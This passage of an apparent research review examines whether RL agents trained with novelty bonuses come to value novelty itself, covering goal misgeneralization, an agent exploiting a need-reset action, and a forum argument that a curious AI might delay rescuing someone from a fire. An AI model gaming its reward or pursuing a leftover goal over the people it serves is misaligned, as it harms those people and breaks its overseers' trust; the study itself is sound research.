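| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The divergence of 0.40 for visit counts on DoorKey means that the agent spent 20% of its time on different squares. For the ICM on FourRooms, where the agent and the goal start in random places, the share was 38%.

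We can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference the bonuses caused. Two agents trained without a bonus would also differ, because they start with different random weights and have different experiences. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues do not report the divergence between such pairs, so the table has no baseline for ordinary variation. That variation must be considerable on at least two maps, the small DoorKey and RedBlueDoors. On each, two of the ten runs without a bonus never learned the task, and a failed agent spends its time very differently from a successful one. Measuring the divergence between pairs of runs without a bonus would need no further training.

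GRM lowered the divergence between policies trained with a bonus and those trained without one in five of the twelve comparisons, and raised it in seven. Its effect on success was also mixed. On the large DoorKey, six of ten runs learned the task with GRM and visit counts, compared with four with visit counts alone. On RedBlueDoors, every run succeeded with visit counts alone, but only seven did with GRM added.

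A higher divergence isn't necessarily bad, because the agent without a bonus was often not very good. In the empty room, it sometimes took unnecessary turns, while the agent with the maximum-entropy bonus followed an almost perfect path. But on FourRooms, most bonuses lowered the average reward, and the agents spent time searching within rooms instead of heading for the next one. Agents trained with visit counts still strayed from the efficient route on several maps at the end of training.

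Some of these habits might have disappeared with more training. The paper variously gives the length of each run as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames. Its settings of 16 parallel copies, 128 steps per round and 1,000 rounds give about 2 million. Kayal and colleagues, whose experiment this one builds on, trained for 40 million. GRM's guarantee concerns the best possible policy, and many agents were probably still far from it after such short runs.

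### A drive that the agent can reset

An agent may also be able to change the internal quantity from which its bonus is computed. Metoyer tested this with the searched reward described earlier. Each of its four events, such as seeing a new view or picking something up, has a need h_k between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 and falls when the event happens. The needs combine into a drive,

V = Σ_k w_k h_k²

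and the agent's intrinsic reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. The weight for picking something up is 0.632, so that need contributes 0.632 × 0.25 = 0.158 to the drive at the start. Picking up a key brings the need to zero and earns the agent 0.158.

Metoyer then trained new agents on the 8 × 8 DoorKey task, with an extra action that set all four needs to zero. The action carried no penalty and had not been available during the search that produced the reward. Each condition had 20 runs.

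| | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 | 4 |
| Intrinsic return per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Resets as a share of steps, end of training | – | 7.9% |

The result with the reset was even worse than the 0.286 that agents achieved on this task without intrinsic reward, although the two results came from runs with different random seeds.

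This collapse likely happened because the reset removed the agents' guidance. The needs for picking up, dropping and opening never grow back within an episode, so after one reset the agent earns nothing for picking up the key or opening the door. The agents' behaviour fits this account. They used the reset less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would, but their actions stayed close to random until the end of training, as one would expect if they had little to learn from. Metoyer did not test this explanation. The condition for avoiding the goal doesn't explain the collapse, because the intrinsic rewards form a telescoping sum and an agent can never earn more than the starting drive of 0.64 in an episode. It could collect that with one reset and then still solve the task for the extrinsic reward.

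The result is more relevant to internal drives in general than to novelty. Only one of the four needs concerns anything new, and the reset emptied all of them at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of losing the novelty reward. An earlier hand-designed reward by the same researcher, also based on needs, failed in the same way. The weakness is that the agent can satisfy a need without doing what the need was meant to encourage, which could happen just as easily with a drive for food or safety. Visit counts and RND don't have this weakness unless the agent can alter the table or the predictor network. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used to select a reward, since a search can only reject rewards for failures that occur during the search.

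## Whether agents come to value novelty itself

A trained agent that walks into an unfamiliar room may be looking for the goal, repeating a habit or seeking novelty for its own sake. An observer can't tell which from that action alone. It helps to separate five things:

- A bonus in training is a number that the training program adds to the reward. It stops when training stops.
- A value estimate shaped by the bonus is a prediction of future return that still includes bonuses the agent used to earn.
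- A habit of exploring is a tendency of the frozen policy to enter new places, whatever they lead to.
- Exploration is a means if the agent seeks out new places because this helps it reach something else, and stops when it no longer helps.
- Novelty is an end if the agent seeks it out with nothing else to gain, and gives up some task reward for it.

An agent values novelty itself only if novelty is an end for it.

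Whether value estimates matter after training depends on the algorithm. In PPO, the value network, which predicts returns, only helps calculate updates, so it has no influence on a frozen policy. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so old bonuses can still affect its choices after training. The policy and value networks in a method like PPO can also learn different things, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the platform game CoinRun, their policy learned to move right, while the value network learned to associate reward with a location.

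### What a frozen policy can carry

A frozen policy without memory chooses its actions from the current observation alone. If a room looks the same on the first visit and the hundredth, the policy acts the same way both times, so it cannot seek out what is new. It can only approach features that earned a bonus in training, such as a moving skull, and it keeps approaching them no matter how common they become.

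There are two partial exceptions. The observation may contain a record of the past, like the map of visited squares that Stanton and Clune gave their agent. A network may also react unusually to an object unlike anything in its training data, but that reaction can't wear off, because the policy doesn't change as the agent sees more of the object.

Memory removes this limit. Suppose a junction leads to ten dead ends and always looks the same to the agent. An agent without memory can do no better than pick at random, so it needs about 29 trips on average to see all ten, while an agent that remembers where it has been needs ten.

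Whether an agent comes to value novelty itself also depends on the kind of bonus. An episodic bonus can teach a policy with memory to go where it has not yet been in this episode, and the policy can still apply that rule without the bonus. A lifetime bonus depends on visit counts or a predictor network in the training program. The policy's memory usually resets after each episode, so a frozen policy cannot check what is new compared with all of training.

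The policy need not receive any information about the bonus while it acts. In experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues, a separate network computed the features for the E3B bonus from the current observation, without access to the agent's memory. The bonus could influence the policy only through the reward during training. Malegaonkar and colleagues did not examine whether the bonus changed what the agent's memory stored.

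Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, try to train a policy to explore new environments efficiently. The policy takes the history of the episode as input and trains on intrinsic reward alone, in many environments drawn from the same distribution as the new ones. The reward comes from a separate, frozen sequence model. This model predicts each observation from the history, so it can learn about an environment within an episode without any change to its weights.

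What such a policy learns depends on the flaws of the reward. If the reward is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observation s, its average is

I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

Here h is the history and θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment. The first term is the information that s provides about θ. The second is the irreducible randomness that causes the noisy-TV problem, so a policy trained on surprise could still seek out noise in environments that have no bonus.

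Elmoznino and colleagues prefer to reward an observation for how much it improves the model's later predictions. This reward is still biased in general, because a state can help predict the next state without revealing anything about θ. They prove that the reward approaches the information gain as episodes get longer in a simpler class of problems, where an action's effect doesn't depend on the current state. In their experiments on these problems, the resulting policies explored optimally.

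### A habit that outlasts training

The best evidence that a habit of exploring can survive in a frozen policy comes from Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*. They used Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. The agent received no task reward, only an episodic novelty reward at each step:

r = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here, s is a shrunken version of the current screen and s_k is its k-th nearest neighbour among earlier screens from the same episode. They trained a policy with a small memory using PPO, then ran it on new levels without further training. For comparison, they trained other agents on the games' own rewards. The table shows how much lower the agents scored on new levels than on the 200 levels they had trained on.

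| Game | Trained on novelty | Trained on task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The policies kept exploring in places they had never encountered, and on these games exploration transferred better than skill at the task. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can memorise the specific behaviour that a task reward leads to, while exploration is too varied to memorise. They built an agent that follows ten task-trained policies when enough of them agree, and otherwise follows the exploring policy for a few steps. It solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method.

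This doesn't show that the exploring policy valued novelty. Zisselman and colleagues checked that its training performance was nearly optimal by comparing it with wall-following, which means keeping one hand on the wall. A wall-follower only needs to know which way it is facing, not which places are new. Procgen's mazes have no loops, so wall-following reaches every corridor. The trained policy may have learned something similar. Testing it in a maze with loops would help settle this, because a wall-follower can circle a loop forever, while an agent that seeks unvisited squares would leave it.

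The exploring policy also learned to avoid the goal, since reaching it ended the episode. This policy had never earned anything for reaching the goal, so its avoidance isn't evidence that it would sacrifice reward for novelty. An agent trained on both the exploration reward and the goal reward would be a better test.

### The case for a lasting goal

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In their CoinRun experiment, the agent was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. No training update could favour the coin over the end of the level, or the reverse, because the two were always in the same place,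 as with the maze goal that always sat in the same corner.

An agent could learn to pursue novelty, just as agents trained to collect a coin learned to head for the right-hand end of the level. If an agent trains in many environments with different goals, and the bonus rewards novelty in all of them, then seeking novelty may be the rule that works most consistently. Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to prefer proxies that earn reward more often than the intended goal does, and a novelty bonus typically gives reward far more often than a sparse task does. Unlike reaching the right-hand end, however, novelty is explicitly part of the training reward, so an agent that goes on seeking it has learned the mixed reward correctly and is mistaken only relative to the task.

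An agent can also come to pursue a means as if it were an end. In *Keys and Chests*, another of their environments, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the test had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return.

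Exploration resembles the keys because it is useful whenever the agent doesn't know where the goal is. An agent trained only in such situations might keep exploring even when it does know. But the key collectors were networks without memory, and they may have been following a habit, "take any key", that worked very well in training but no longer fitted the situation.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish an agent that is pursuing a goal from one that is not. They compare the probability of the agent's behaviour if it were pursuing some reward with its probability under policies that have no goal. If the first probability is higher on average and the agent earns little task reward, they count this as goal misgeneralization. One could apply the same comparison to exploration, with novelty as the candidate reward and wall-following among the policies that have no goal.

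*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) contrasts an agent that values only chests with one that also values keys for their own sake. The two behave almost alike on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect them all. By analogy, a test of whether an agent values novelty itself needs levels where unfamiliar places are plentiful and exploring them doesn't help.

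The CoinRun results also suggest a remedy. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Adding a few levels where novelty is available but useless might weaken an attraction to novelty, if the agent receives no novelty bonus in them.

### The case against

Most lifetime bonuses fade. *RIDE* (2020) measured the average bonus during training on a MiniGrid task with many rooms. The bonuses from visit counts, the ICM and RND fell to very low values early in training, while the paper's own bonus, which rewards actions that have a large impact on the environment, was still higher after 100 million frames. Once a bonus is close to zero, most updates come from the task reward. Noise can keep some bonuses from fading, which may bias the trained policy, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns.

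The task reward may also overwrite a habit of exploring, since wandering delays reaching the goal and updates should discourage it. But updates can only do this in situations the agent still encounters. By the end of training in a limited set of environments, it may rarely meet anything unfamiliar, so neither the bonus nor the task reward would still shape its response to unfamiliar places. That response might survive until somebody puts the agent in a new environment, or it might disappear because updates for other situations change the same weights. Policy gradient theory alone can't tell us which will happen.

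A reward need not become the agent's goal, because it affects the policy only by weighting updates during training. In a single fixed maze, an agent can earn every bonus by memorising a route through the unfamiliar squares. If the walls are then moved, it may simply repeat the old turns. A lasting goal of seeking novelty is more plausible after training in varied environments, where no fixed route works, if the agent has enough memory to recognise what is new.

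### Exploration learned without a bonus

An agent can also learn to explore because exploring earns task reward. If agents trained without a bonus learn to explore too, exploration in a frozen policy is weak evidence about the bonus's effect.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, used a form of Q-learning to train the language model Llama 3.2 3B to estimate the value of actions. In their first task, the agent chose among three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. These chances stayed the same for an average of 30 episodes, then changed. The agent's input included its recent actions and rewards. It received no bonus, and in tests it always took the action with the highest estimated value.

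They scaled the scores so that 0 means random play and 1 means always knowing the best machine. The agent scored 0.704. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible payout rate for each machine and picks the highest, scored 0.614. Shorter blocks lowered the agent's score:

| Average episodes per block | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's score | 0.704 | 0.509 | 0.325 | 0.043 |

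With the longer blocks but a memory of only 32 tokens, the score was −0.052. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges only if the environment has recurring structure and the agent can remember earlier episodes.

The scores are indirect evidence for this, because they measure reward, not exploration. When the machines change after every episode, nothing the agent learns is useful, so no strategy could do better than chance. An agent with too little memory can try all three machines and still score badly because it forgets the results. The experiments show clearly that exploration increases reward only under these two conditions, but less clearly that the agents stopped exploring without them.

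The agent's choices are more direct evidence. They varied a lot between trials when its memory contained little experience of the current machines, and became nearly deterministic with more experience. An agent that valued novelty for its own sake would have a reason to keep trying the less familiar machines.

The same method also worked in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes. In one example, the share of time it spent in holes fell from about 9% in the first three episodes to 0.2% from the eighth episode on. Its search narrowed less clearly. It spent about 85% of its early steps on two squares, the start and the one next to it, and still spent 73% there later on, partly because it kept walking into walls.

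Some of this exploration may be a side effect of noisy value estimates, rather than something the agent values in itself or does to earn more reward later. Rentschler and Roberts trained one version of the agent to maximize only the current episode's reward, so it had no incentive to gather information for later episodes. On the slot machines, it still explored and did about as well. They suggest that the language model's value estimates vary almost at random when it has little evidence, which has the same effect as Thompson sampling. In the grid world, removing the long-term incentive lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, so planning ahead seems to matter there.

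A bonus can also teach an agent a useful behavior that the task reward then maintains. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested such a case in a MiniGrid task where a cue near the start shows which way to turn at a distant junction. The agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, so it has to go and look for the cue. Without a bonus, agents with three of the five types of memory network did no better than guessing. With the E3B bonus, their success rates rose by 42 to 48 percentage points. The tests measured only task success, and looking for the cue was always useful, so the result isn't evidence that the agents valued looking for its own sake.

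### Rewards that stop favouring new places

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, asked what kind of intrinsic reward would emerge if its only purpose were to help an agent earn task reward. They used two levels of learning. An agent starts with random weights and trains by policy gradient on the intrinsic reward alone, over a "lifetime" of many episodes. A second network produces that reward from the whole history of the lifetime, and is trained to increase the total task reward the agent earns in that lifetime. Each lifetime has a new agent and a new task, but the reward network carries over.

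In one task, the agent searched a set of rooms for an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for all 200 episodes of a lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then stopped favouring new places and encouraged it to return to the goal. Ordinary bonuses based on visit counts or the ICM tended to keep the agent exploring after it had found the goal.

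In another task, three objects had unknown values that stayed fixed for the agent's lifetime. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C and then return to the better one, but discouraged it from trying B. B's value was as uncertain as C's, but it was not worth finding out because B could never be the best choice.

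So even a learned reward can come to encourage curiosity as a means to another end. The learned reward depended on what the agent still needed to know, which a count of visits does not capture. Zheng and colleagues found that the reward network needed the lifetime history to do this and performed worse with only the current step. Their work doesn't show what the trained agents would do after being frozen, since the reward was still training them.

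*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that came to prefer a place associated with curiosity. The agent moves around an 11 × 11 grid with no task reward. Whenever the agent enters a certain square in the middle, the program picks a random target near the top and the agent heads straight for it. The setup imitates a reader who keeps returning to a bookshop for new books but doesn't reread the old ones.

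While the agent is curious, the program calculates a temporary value V_c for every square, which is more negative the farther the square is from the target. It also updates the agent's lasting estimate V of the square x that the agent is leaving, where x′ is the next square:

V(x) ← V(x) + α [r + γV(x′) − V(x) − V_c(x)]

Because V_c is negative, subtracting it raises V. The middle square is four steps from any target, so with γ = 0.9 its temporary value is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73) = −3.44. With α = 0.01, the first departure raises its lasting value by about 0.034. The target's temporary value is zero, so reaching it adds nothing to its lasting value. After 5,000 steps, averaged over 30 runs, the middle square had the highest value on the grid, while the targets' values stayed close to zero. The agent regularly went straight to the middle square.

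This is a preference for a place where curiosity arises, not for novelty in general, and the designers built it into the update rule. The agent was also still learning. If its values were frozen, it would presumably keep going to the middle square even after that square stopped producing targets. Something similar happened without freezing in a much wider grid, where the agent in one run spent most of its time in an area it had crossed on the way to an earlier target. Passing through while curious had raised the area's value, which then declined only very slowly.

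### An unrewarded object that opens a richer room

A 2026 abstract from Barcelona, *Towards a Unified Framework for Investigating Intrinsic Motivation*, bears more directly on the question of ends and means. Agents collect rewards in two rooms joined by a corridor. The first room contains an object and few rewards, and the second contains more rewards. Touching the object opens the second room but earns no reward. The object's position and identity change between trials, so the agents can't learn to look for one particular thing. Networks with and without memory learned the task and became attracted to the object. The abstract describes this as an intrinsic preference for an unrewarding item.

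The agent seems to approach the object as a means to reward. The object always opened the richer room, so an agent that cared only about reward would approach it too. Testing whether the preference is intrinsic would require disconnecting the object from the door, and the abstract reports no such test. An agent that approached the object only as a means should lose interest once it had evidence that doing so no longer affected the door, for example because the door was already open. An agent that kept approaching might value the object for its own sake, or might have formed a habit like that of the key collectors.

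It's also unclear whether novelty attracted the agents. Networks without memory learned the task, so recognising the object can't have required comparing it with earlier observations. The agents may have learned to approach whatever stood out from the rest of the room. An experimenter could test this by adding a second object that the agent has already visited in the same trial. An agent attracted to novelty should prefer the new one.

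### Curiosity and human interests

People who discuss AI safety in online forums disagree about what a lasting attraction to novelty would mean. Some argue that because people play, read and explore without expecting any outside reward, AI systems might also come to value rewards they generate themselves, and that this might be a sign of general intelligence. Critics reply that even very simple agents can have intrinsic rewards, which seems right, since a table of visit counts is enough to produce one. This doesn't settle whether an agent trained on such a reward values anything.

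Another argument is that curiosity will probably be essential for training capable systems, at least early on, but would conflict with human interests if it lasted. An AI system that cared about a person trapped in a fire, and also about finding out how people behave in fires, would have a reason to delay the rescue. On this view, a sufficiently capable system no longer needs the drive. It can look for information when that is useful, as a person reads a dull book to learn something they need. A chess program likewise learns to protect its queen without a special reward.

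Others object that situations change, and that a system without curiosity might overlook something important, such as a nearby fire hose. This is less worrying because Rentschler and Roberts's agents looked for useful information without a bonus. But those tasks were small, and the training data came from random actions, which were enough to find the rewards. In games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, random actions almost never find a reward, so curiosity may be needed during training even if the finished agent could do without it.

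How serious the conflict would be depends on what the agent gives up for novelty. A household robot can harmlessly glance into a new cupboard on its way to the kitchen, but leaving a pan on the stove to do so would be dangerous. We couldn't predict which it will do just from knowing that it was trained with a bonus.

### A decisive test

The most informative experiment would train agents with and without a bonus, freeze their weights, and then compare them. Both groups should have the same network architecture, including a memory, train on the same levels, and reach the same task score. Separate groups for lifetime and episodic bonuses would be useful. Each group needs many training runs, because testing one network over thousands of episodes gives little information about the bonus's average effect.

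In some levels, the agent would see the goal from the start and have an open path to it. Such levels also have to appear in training, so that all agents can learn that exploring is pointless when they can see the goal. In the test, a side room would contain an object unlike anything in training. Matched levels would have a familiar object there, or nothing.

The experimenter could then vary the length of the detour. If the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, a detour of five steps lowers the return by about 5%, and one of 20 steps by about 18%. If agents trained with a bonus took the 20-step detour for a new object but not for a familiar one, and agents trained without a bonus took it for neither, that would be good evidence that the bonus had left behind a goal of seeking novelty strong enough to outweigh the 18% loss. The comparison with familiar objects matters because an agent might also take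 a detour because it navigates poorly.

| What the policy has learned | New but useless object | Same object later in the episode | Longer detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to formerly novel features | Approaches it if it has those features | Approaches it again | Little change |
| Habit of exploring | May pass by it, as it would a familiar object | Depends on the route | Little change |
| Exploration as a means | Ignores it | Ignores it | No detour at any length |
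| Novelty as an end | Approaches it | Loses interest | Goes less often as the cost rises |

No published experiment of this kind seems to exist for game-playing agents, robotic agents or language models. This is less certain for language models because the literature on them is growing so fast.

The closest experiments each lack something needed to answer this question. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) borrowed a test from animal research, in which researchers record how quickly an animal investigates a new object. Its agents explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared in magenta, a colour they had never encountered. But the intrinsic reward stayed on and was the only reward, so the test measured how the agents responded to a bonus, not whether they would still seek novelty without one.

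Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how a language model responds to an object that is useless but not new. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid worlds described in text. In one version, they told the model that keys open doors, but the grid contained a key and no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

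Keys are usually useful, both in games and in the text that language models learn from, so the model seems to have pursued a means to other goals in a setting where it didn't help. The experiment also didn't compare the model with a matched one trained differently. But its method would work well for testing novelty if an unfamiliar symbol replaced the key.

Some language models are also trained with rewards for seeking information. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) rewards a model for asking questions that help it learn about its user. One could freeze that model and test whether it still asks questions when it already knows the answer, or when the answer is irrelevant to the user's request. Such questions would waste the user's time, and comparing the model with a matched one trained without the reward would show how much the reward contributed to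 this behavior.

Zhai and colleagues trained two search models, one with a novelty bonus and one without. These are the closest thing to a matched pair of language models, although a hardware conflict stopped the training with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps. The researchers compared only which questions the models could answer, not whether either would search for useless information.

Their bonus also shows how hard it can be for a model to learn to value novelty. The bonus depended on what other attempts in the training batch had retrieved. The model could not see those attempts, so it could not tell which searches would count as new. It could learn to search less predictably, or to favour sources it seldom used, but not to recognise novelty as the bonus defined it. The bonuses that compare a model's answer with others in its group have the same problem. A bonus for finding something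 not yet mentioned in the same conversation would be more likely to produce a lasting goal, because the model can check its own context for what is new.
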